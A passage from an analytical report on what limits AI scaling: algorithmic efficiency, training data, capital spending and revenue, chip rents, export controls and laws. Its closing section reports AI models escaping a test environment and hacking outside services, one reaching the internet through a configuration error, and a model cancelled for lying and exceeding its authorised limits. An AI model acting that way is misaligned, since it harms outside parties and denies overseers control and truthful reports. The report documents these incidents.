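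The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure includes post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason. Newer models may also have seen some of the test questions during training, which would make them look more efficient than they are. Many of them also reason at length before they answer, so they need more compute each time someone uses them, which offsets some of the savings from training.

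The choice of accuracy target can greatly change the measured rate of progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates how fast the compute needed to reach several accuracy levels on an image test has fallen. For 60% accuracy, a little below AlexNet's level, it halved every 7.7 months, or 2.9x a year. For 88%, near the best score at the time, it halved every 0.67 months. Sustained for a year, that would be an implausible reduction of about 250,000x. The first model to reach a record score often uses more compute than necessary, and the next few quickly reach the same score with less.

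Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find a similar spread among language models. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods adopted across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. Yet the compute used for the smallest model to reach one low score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

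The larger numbers are for catching up with existing models. A developer who wants a small model to match last year's large one can copy methods that already work and train on the large model's answers. Making a model better than any before it is harder, and has so far taken much more compute. Over the period Mertens and colleagues studied, the best model at the end used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

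For a company that wants to build the world's best model without more chips, 3x or 4x a year is probably a better guide to software progress than 60x. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who can see figures that outsiders can't, guessed about 4x in 2025. But Mertens and colleagues rely mainly on one test, and their data stop in early 2025, so they miss most of the recent growth in reasoning training.

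All these estimates also depend on statistical assumptions that are hard to check. If the companies with the best methods also have the most chips, researchers can mistakenly attribute gains from the methods to the chips. They can make the opposite error if developers with few chips have the best methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

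### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms save much more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Until 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Their successors, Transformers, can look back at every earlier word directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares how much compute the two kinds, trained at a range of sizes, needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues, it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's training runs and 352 times as much at the scale of 2023's.

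Developers made another such gain by dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text. The rule they had followed made models too large for the text they learned from. In 2022 a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla showed that model size and training text should grow together, which was worth 3.7x at 2023's scale. The other improvements in the paper's total come to only 2.6x over eleven years. The improvements the paper tested also overlap. Together they gave a 7.9x gain, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7x.

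This means efficiency can appear to grow even when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose companies train the same mixture-of-experts design in ever larger runs. Measured against an LSTM, the design seems to become 63% more efficient each year because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs grow, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x.

If most gains work this way, algorithms and chips are complements, and a shortage of chips also slows software progress. Researchers would also struggle to recognise good ideas, because a method that works best in a large run may look no better than its rivals, or even worse, in a small test.

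The 352x figure comes from a long extrapolation, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, over 2,000 times fewer than the 70-billion-number model above. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large runs, but suggest this may be because developers expected to have the chips and so looked for algorithms that suit large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

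### If spending on chips stopped growing

If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, gains of 1.5x a year from hardware and 3x from algorithms would multiply effective compute by 4.5^5, or about 1,845, over five years. If spending also kept growing at 2.5x a year, the figure would be about 180,000.

If better algorithms depend on larger experiments, flat spending would slow algorithmic progress too. When spending grew 2.5x a year, compute grew 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75x a year and algorithms improved 3x. With flat spending, compute grows only 1.5x a year, which is about 31% of the earlier rate on a log scale (3.75^0.31 ≈ 1.5). If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, algorithms improve 3^0.31 ≈ 1.4x a year.

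| Share of algorithmic growth that depends on compute growth | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic gain over five years | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3x | 243x | 1,845x |
| Half | 2.05x | 36x | 275x |
| All | 1.4x | 5.4x | 41x |

Even in the bottom row, effective compute grows 2.1x a year, faster than hardware alone, but the industry ends up with about one forty-fifth of the effective compute in the top row. Actual growth will probably fall between the two. Researchers would adapt to having fewer chips than they hoped for, but Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that progress at the frontier would slow noticeably.

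Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme case, in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that, better algorithms don't raise capability unless T also grows, so a fixed amount of training compute puts a ceiling on capability. Nobody has shown that AI works like this, and the formula is useful mainly as a warning against multiplying 3x by itself indefinitely.

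### Running short of text

Larger training runs also need more data. For each token a model reads, training takes about six operations per number in the model. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times the compute should use a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. The compute in the largest runs grows about 5x a year, so the text should grow by the square root of 5, or about 2.2x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training datasets have grown about 2.5x a year.

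The amount people write grows by less than 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's, so it would need about 20 times as much text. If a typical model is now trained on 30 trillion tokens, as LeCun says, the run would need 600 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of the supply in 2030 ranges from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, so the run could be short of data or have more than 30 times what it needed.

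Researchers disagree about whether better algorithms make up more for scarce compute or for scarce data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* finds that they have helped developers who lack compute more than those who lack data. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' view that most progress in language models is "data-augmenting", meaning that models learn more from the same text. Both could be right, since the studies looked at different kinds of model.

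Developers can also choose their text more carefully by removing duplicates and junk. Epoch AI thinks that better data, rather than cleverer algorithms, might explain most of the measured progress in software. The size of the effect is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a study that claims a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own dataset, but in the same study most older web datasets are within 3x of one another. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give a one-time boost, because a developer can throw out the junk only once. Filtering also makes the shortage of text worse. A developer that keeps the best tenth of 400 trillion tokens has 40 trillion left, barely more than a typical model already uses.

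AI models can write more training text themselves, but training on it carelessly makes later models worse. If a fact appears once in every million sentences, a model that has learned this frequency perfectly still has a 37% chance of leaving it out when it writes a million sentences. A model trained only on that text can't learn the fact. If each model trains only on a million sentences from the one before, about 73% of such facts are gone after five generations. As rare facts disappear and common ones survive, the text gradually becomes blander and less accurate about anything unusual. Keeping the original human text in every training set prevents most of this loss, though it doesn't add anything new.

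Simulated tasks can give a model new information from outside itself. A developer can give a model a programming problem, let it try a hundred solutions, run them all and train it on the ones that work. Games and mathematics problems with checkable answers provide the same kind of feedback. Genewein and colleagues think such self-generated experience may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly. This training works best where a computer can check the result, which may be one reason models are so much better at mathematics than at work that needs judgement.

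This kind of data uses a lot of compute. For each number in the model, writing a token takes about two operations and training on it takes six. If only one attempt in a hundred is good enough to keep, each useful token takes 200 operations to produce and 6 to learn from. A token of human text takes only the 6, so a useful generated token needs about 34 times as much compute. Developers with plenty of chips can therefore make up for a shortage of text, but they need even more chips to do it.

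### The cost of thinking longer

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent methods make models more capable but much more expensive to run. His argument is mainly about reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, but pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the switch to reasoning helped about as much as 10x more pretraining compute. Suppose a plain model answers in 500 tokens and a reasoning model of the same size writes 10,000, so each answer takes about 20 times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a plain model with 10x the pretraining compute would be about 3.2 times as large, so its answers would take only about 3.2 times as much compute. Reasoning uses less compute overall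 for a few very hard problems, because it avoids the larger training run, but the larger run could use less for a service that answers billions of questions.

Epoch AI's answer to this kind of worry rests on how quickly the cost of a given ability falls. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites its finding that the price of reaching a fixed score has dropped by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the test and the score. Much of that drop comes from cheaper chips, competition and small models trained on the answers of large ones. Tadepalli puts the part due to better algorithms at 3.2x a year on a test of graduate-level science, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 6.75x. Hardware adds about 1.3x. Together they give 4.2x a year, enough to cancel a 20-fold increase in cost in about two years. (The estimate comes from a small number of open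 models over a short period, so two years is a rough figure.)

Falling prices don't fully answer Ord, because they apply to abilities that models already have. Last year's best model will soon be cheap to use, but people who always want the newest one may face another 20-fold increase just as falling prices have offset the last one. A developer short of chips then has to choose between offering its best model to a few customers and offering a weaker one to everybody.

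## Will investors and customers pay for continued growth?

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta run the world's largest data centres, so their capital expenditure is a fair guide to spending on AI hardware. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times, and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, $28 billion went to businesses other than its cloud division, AWS.

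| | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Plan for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |

Alphabet forecasts capital expenditure of more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Its finance chief told analysts that spending would "increase significantly" and promised details with the next results. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than this year. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely. Bank of America, which may be counting more companies, estimates up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which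 now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That would be more than any of the four is spending in 2026.

### Profits, debt and share sales

Until recently the four companies could pay for their data centres out of their own profits. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more on capital expenditure than their operations brought in.

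They have raised the difference from investors. The four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Alphabet also plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 includes a cash shortfall of $163 billion, which implies that the companies would still pay for about $1 trillion of the spending themselves. This is a lot of debt, but it isn't a sign of desperation in businesses this profitable.

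Shareholders have started to object, though. Alphabet's shares had their worst trading day ever after its October results, falling almost 13% even though its cloud revenue had doubled. The cash drain was only part of the reason. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also describes fears that AI is taking business from Google's search engine. Shares rose at Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash left over in the quarter.

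Chipmakers provide some of the money too. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's $95 billion sale, and Meta buys chips from companies like these. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by a brokerage's technology chief, describes an earlier proposal by Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Such deals can be sound, but they make demand harder to judge because part of the seller's revenue was originally its own money.

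Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius are more exposed because they borrow to build data centres, then rent the capacity to giants like Microsoft. They suffer quickly when interest rates rise or lenders become reluctant. Their troubles can also hold back much richer customers. According to 聯合新聞網, Microsoft spent $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

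The AI laboratories rely on investors more than the technology giants do, and investors are treating the two largest laboratories very differently. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The previous record for an initial public offering was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the price rose more than 34% on the first day, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The price later fell below $83, then recovered to 45% above the offering price by early December.

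OpenAI is still private. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Since then it has cut the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation, $1.25 trillion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) says OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, but the outlet is little known and the number needs confirming. Investors have just put $81 billion into Anthropic, so they still have money for AI but seem to have doubts about OpenAI in particular.

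### Why spending has to slow down

The four companies' spending is rising 78% this year, while the world economy, measured in dollars, is growing about 5%. If both rates continued, their spending would go from $730 billion a year to a tenth of world output in a little over five years. Investment of all kinds, including houses, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of world output, so AI hardware would take two-fifths of it. People would then have to build far less of everything else or consume much less.

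AI could loosen this limit by making the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a feedback loop in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips. But the loop would have to be very strong to sustain the present pace. Once AI hardware takes as large a share of output as people will tolerate, spending on it can grow only as fast as output does. Even if AI made the world economy grow 20% a year, faster than any large country has managed for long, output would grow only a quarter as fast as capital expenditure is growing this year.

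Spending growth may already be slowing. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would be 37% more than in 2026, and Bank of America's forecast of $1.16 trillion would be 59% more. But chips give about 1.5x more compute per dollar each year, so even a 37% rise would let companies buy about twice as much new compute in 2027 as in 2026.

### What a year's spending has to earn

Investors will keep paying only if customers eventually pay them back. The revenue needed depends mainly on how long the machines last. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and network equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% goes on data centres, which last between seven and forty years.

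Suppose that three-quarters of the four companies' $730 billion this year is for AI, or about $550 billion. Suppose also that they all divide it as Alphabet does, that the buildings last twenty years, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. The sum then works like a mortgage, with equal payments that cover both the loan and the interest:

- The servers cost $358 billion, and paying that off over six years takes $82 billion a year.
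- The buildings cost $192 billion, and paying that off over twenty years takes $23 billion a year.

That makes $105 billion a year for the hardware and buildings alone. Revenue also has to cover electricity, repairs, researchers, sales staff and profit for the AI company. If half of revenue goes to the hardware and buildings, customers would have to pay about $210 billion a year for six years to justify what the four companies are spending in 2026.

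The figure would rise to $270 billion if the servers were worth nothing after four years, and fall to $180 billion if they lasted eight. So far old chips have held their value well. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports Nvidia's claim that customers who renew leases on its Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, now pay up to twice the original rent. But a shortage raises the rent of any working chip, and this one may well end before today's chips are six years old.

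Each year's spending adds to the revenue that customers must provide, because the earlier machines still have to earn their keep. The table applies the same assumptions to other years. (Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, when AI's share was probably lower than three-quarters.)

| Year of spending | Capital expenditure | Yearly revenue needed for that year's machines | Running total |
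|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $120 billion | $190 billion |
| 2026 | $730 billion | $210 billion | $400 billion |
| 2027, if Fitzgerald is right | $1,000 billion | $290 billion | $690 billion |

### What AI earns now

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate is about $50 billion, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic's is its booked quarterly revenue multiplied by four, while OpenAI's adds active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Because Anthropic grew during the quarter, its run rate by the end of September was probably above $68 billion.

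The numbers also rest on very different evidence. Anthropic's come from its prospectus, where false statements can lead to lawsuits, while many of OpenAI's come from anonymous sources in press reports.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in Q3 2026 | $17 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, spending commitments | $895 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of September | Close to $50 billion | Friar, in a published interview |
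| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November | About $50 billion | **Unnamed sources** |
| OpenAI, cash use in 2026 and 2027 | $45 billion and $40 billion | **Unnamed sources** |
| OpenAI, forecast revenue for 2027 | $105 billion | **Unnamed sources** |
| OpenAI, compute commitments to 2030 | About $750 billion | Wall Street Journal, no source given |

The Anthropic figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's run rate and commitments come from a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) attributes the cash use and the forecast to a report in The Information. Numbers from unnamed sources deserve caution. In late September Axios reported, also from unnamed sources, that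 OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion a year, $20 billion more than Friar's figure for the same time.

Together Anthropic and OpenAI earn about $118 billion a year, a little over half the revenue needed to pay for this year's machines. But other companies sell AI too. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year before, an increase of $157 billion at a yearly rate. Some of that increase is from ordinary cloud computing, and some is rent paid by Anthropic and OpenAI, which should be left out because their revenue is already counted. If half of the increase is new AI revenue from other customers, the total comes to nearly $200 billion.

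On these rough figures, AI revenue is about half of the $400 billion that the machines of 2024 to 2026 require. This shortfall is less worrying because many of this year's machines have barely started running. Revenue would have to double by the time they are all running, and then grow by another 70% or so to cover 2027's machines. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, so a doubling within a year or two is quite feasible. If growth stopped now, the companies would have paid far too much for their machines.

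OpenAI's finances depend heavily on that growth. A tripling to $105 billion implies revenue of $35 billion this year. Since OpenAI is also using up $45 billion of cash, it is spending about $80 billion. Its plan for 2027 implies spending $145 billion. If it spent that much while revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would use up $95 billion in a year. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If all of that is cash, it would last about 16 months at that rate. OpenAI would presumably cut back long before it ran out, and money would then be its binding constraint.

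Anthropic is in a better position, though its commitments are even larger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026 and that it had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, after $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. But its $895 billion of commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Understanding AI, in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), concludes that Anthropic needs revenue of hundreds of billions a year to recoup them, and thinks it could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation.

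Some commitments can be cancelled early, so their totals overstate how much companies are bound to spend. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. That protects Anthropic if demand is weaker than expected, but it also means SpaceX can't safely count on the money when it decides how much to build.

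### Are customers using more AI?

AI use is spreading steadily among businesses, and large companies are well ahead. In regular US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that pace, it would reach half in nearly five years. Most firms are small, though, so this share is a poor measure of how much large employers spend on AI.

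McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveys bigger companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, it found that 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, meaning they had gone beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need time to learn how to profit from agents. They may also be using the savings to cut prices or buy more AI, neither of which would show up as profit.

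Consumers took up chatbots much faster. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and the Israeli news site ynet reports that Google's Gemini now has a billion users. Most chatbot users pay nothing. ChatGPT's advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, which would be less than $4 for each of those 800 million users. Businesses pay much more, and Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reports that OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now provide most of its revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods.

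Falling prices raise the amount of AI that people use, but they can either raise or lower what people spend on it. According to Nvidia, the price of AI tokens has fallen by nearly 60% since May. After a fall that large, customers have to use 2.5 times as many tokens for sellers to take in the same money. Alphabet's models now process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year ago. If the price per token had also fallen 60% over that year, the tokens would be worth 1.6 times as much in total. (Alphabet gives many of them away, so its revenue from them need not have grown like that.)

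Anthropic's filing, which gives a cleaner measure, shows that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion overall. Without the cuts, revenue would have grown by about $6 billion if customers had used as much, so higher usage outweighed lower prices roughly tenfold. Customers may also have moved to more expensive models, which would help to explain why Anthropic lost so little revenue to price cuts when prices across the industry were falling so fast.

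### How fast can organisations change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will arrive over decades, however fast the models improve. After a method is invented, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn when to trust it, and organisations have to change their jobs, rules and habits around it. Each step takes time, and most depend on how quickly people can adapt.

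Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Early factories replaced the steam engine in the basement with a large electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work. That took about forty years, because it required new buildings, retrained workers and managers who understood why the old layout was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that counts of users can mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

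The forty-year wait is a serious problem for anyone who lends money for chips, because a server has to pay for itself in six years. A company that bought land beside a new power station could hold it until the factories came. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could prove as valuable as electricity and its early investors could still lose heavily, which would make money for new chips scarce for years.

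The best evidence against the view that organisations will need decades to absorb AI is how much businesses already pay for it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, about twelvefold, and the company attributes the latest growth to higher usage. Organisations that are slow to absorb a technology don't usually increase their spending on it that quickly. AI also avoids some of the obstacles that slowed the electrification of factories. It runs on computers that offices already own, a firm can subscribe in an afternoon, and employees can ask the software how to use it.

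However, much of this spending comes from programmers, who are unusually easy to sell to. They choose many of their own tools and can often test immediately whether code works. Even among programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI increases the writing of code far more than the release of software. Spending is also still small compared with the value of the work that AI might do. American employers pay their workers roughly $15 trillion a year, and the worldwide revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is less than 1% of that.

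Both accounts can therefore be partly right. Programming shows that AI can spread very fast where results are easy to check, while McKinsey's flat profit figure suggests that large companies as a whole are changing more slowly. The $400 billion from the table would be about 2.7% of the American wage bill, and a much smaller share of the world's. AI companies could earn that without transforming every office, but they would probably need to gain customers in several large professions besides programming within the next few years.

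### Short supply or weak demand?

Slow revenue growth can mean that customers don't want more AI, or that AI companies lack the chips to serve them. The two look similar in a company's accounts but different in the market for computing:

| | Short supply | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Rise, even for old chips | Fall, with discounts for long contracts |
| Machines | Busy | Idle |
| Access to models | Companies ration it for lack of chips | Anyone can have as much as they like |
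| Price cuts | Bring in more use, which soon fills the machines | Bring in little extra use |

Signs of supply and demand can be misleading. A laboratory may restrict a new model because it fears misuse, not because of a shortage. Token prices can fall while demand for chips is very strong, because better software gets more tokens out of every chip. If the rent of a chip rises by 60% and the price of tokens falls by 60%, a seller keeps the same margin as long as each chip produces four times as many tokens.

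In late 2026, nearly all market signs point to a shortage of computing power. IT之家 reports that, according to Nvidia, the rental price of its B300 chip has risen more than 60% since launch and its cloud customers' machines are fully in use. Nvidia has a strong interest in saying this. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". She has an interest in reassuring investors, but Microsoft would have little reason to regret late deliveries of capacity it couldn't fill.

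Anthropic provides more convincing evidence of demand, as a buyer of computing. It says that computing under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its long-term ones, and it gave this as the main reason for its operating loss. Its profit margin, excluding share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. A company buys short-term capacity when customers arrive before its own data centres are ready. If machines were idle across the industry, their owners would compete to rent them out at low prices.

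Independent figures for rents agree, though they are still crude. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, a good price for a chip that was standard in 2024. Advertised rents for the same chip had a median of $3.53, almost 30% more, so a headline that mixes the two can mislead. Rents for newer chips don't all move together. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the implied rent of the B200 rose 4.7% in the last week of November while that of the B300 fell 5.7%, though one week's change is too little to show a trend.

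Better data should come from S&P Global Energy, which has begun to publish daily rental prices for four Nvidia chips. They cover both ordinary rental and "interruptible" service, in which the provider can take the chip back at any time. Providers sell interruptible time on machines they can't otherwise fill, so if demand weakens, that price should fall first, widening the gap between the two.

OpenAI is the main exception to this picture. Its run rate stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter. The people who gave the Wall Street Journal these figures blamed a cool reception for its new model, GPT-6.2, and didn't mention a lack of chips. That looks like weak demand for OpenAI's products, but demand for AI as a whole can still be strong if customers prefer a rival. Anthropic's slower growth is harder to interpret. Expensive computing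 may have held it back, but Mowshowitz also writes that people disliked several of its models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

However, rising rents show that AI companies want chips. They don't necessarily show that the public wants AI, because some of those companies are paying with investors' money. On the reported figures, OpenAI's customers cover only $35 billion of the $80 billion it is spending this year. Chips could therefore be scarce for a while even if public demand for AI were disappointing. TechRadar makes a similar point and recommends looking at how busy the machines are and how much revenue comes from outside customers. By that standard, Anthropic's purchases are well founded because its customers pay for nearly all of its spending, while OpenAI's depend much more on a forecast.

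Chips currently limit AI more tightly than money does, though OpenAI is the most likely exception among the large buyers. That could change quickly in 2027, when far more capacity will arrive. If the price of interruptible computing time collapses, or if Anthropic gives SpaceX its 90 days' notice without having cheaper chips of its own to move to, demand will have become a tighter limit than the supply of computing.

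## How much do laws and deliberate pauses slow AI scaling?

A company can have enough chips, electricity and money and still not train its next model, because a government forbids it or the company decides to wait. Governments can restrict the inputs to AI, as the United States does by limiting chip exports, or they can regulate the models. In 2026, companies' voluntary slowdowns caused much clearer delays than any law did.

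### Export controls

American companies have needed a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls also cover much of the equipment for making such chips. These restrictions hold back some Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

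It is harder to say how far the controls have set China back. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks American laboratories' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Part of that lead would probably exist without the controls, which Chinese companies can partly avoid by renting chips in other countries. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the government to limit this remote access too.

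Export controls on AI chips probably do little at present to slow AI worldwide. TSMC can sell every AI chip it makes, so a chip that can't go to China goes to a buyer elsewhere. If the chip shortage ended, losing Chinese customers would start to reduce production.

The US government can also change the rules quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Three months later the government promised to grant the licences.

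### Laws on models

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a training run costs only about $22 million, so the leading developers all far exceed the threshold. They must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current annual revenue rate. The Commission can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market, but it has no direct power over a training run in the United States.

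California, Illinois and New York have their own AI laws. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes. New York's law is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Neither California nor New York requires companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

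The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

OpenAI and Anthropic attribute none of their 2026 delays to a law or a regulator. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration "voluntarily", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Laws can still have unseen effects, since a company has more to lose by ignoring a safety plan it has published. They can also keep products out of one region. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images and blamed unpredictable regulation, though the dispute was mainly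 about privacy rules.

Amodei himself thinks the existing measures are too weak. In June Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough".

### What the companies paused

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The model has to run code and use tools to practice realistically, which also gives it a chance to do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

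*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still paused on 1 September.

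A wider pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

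OpenAI also cancelled one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the launch had been planned for October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised limits or telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

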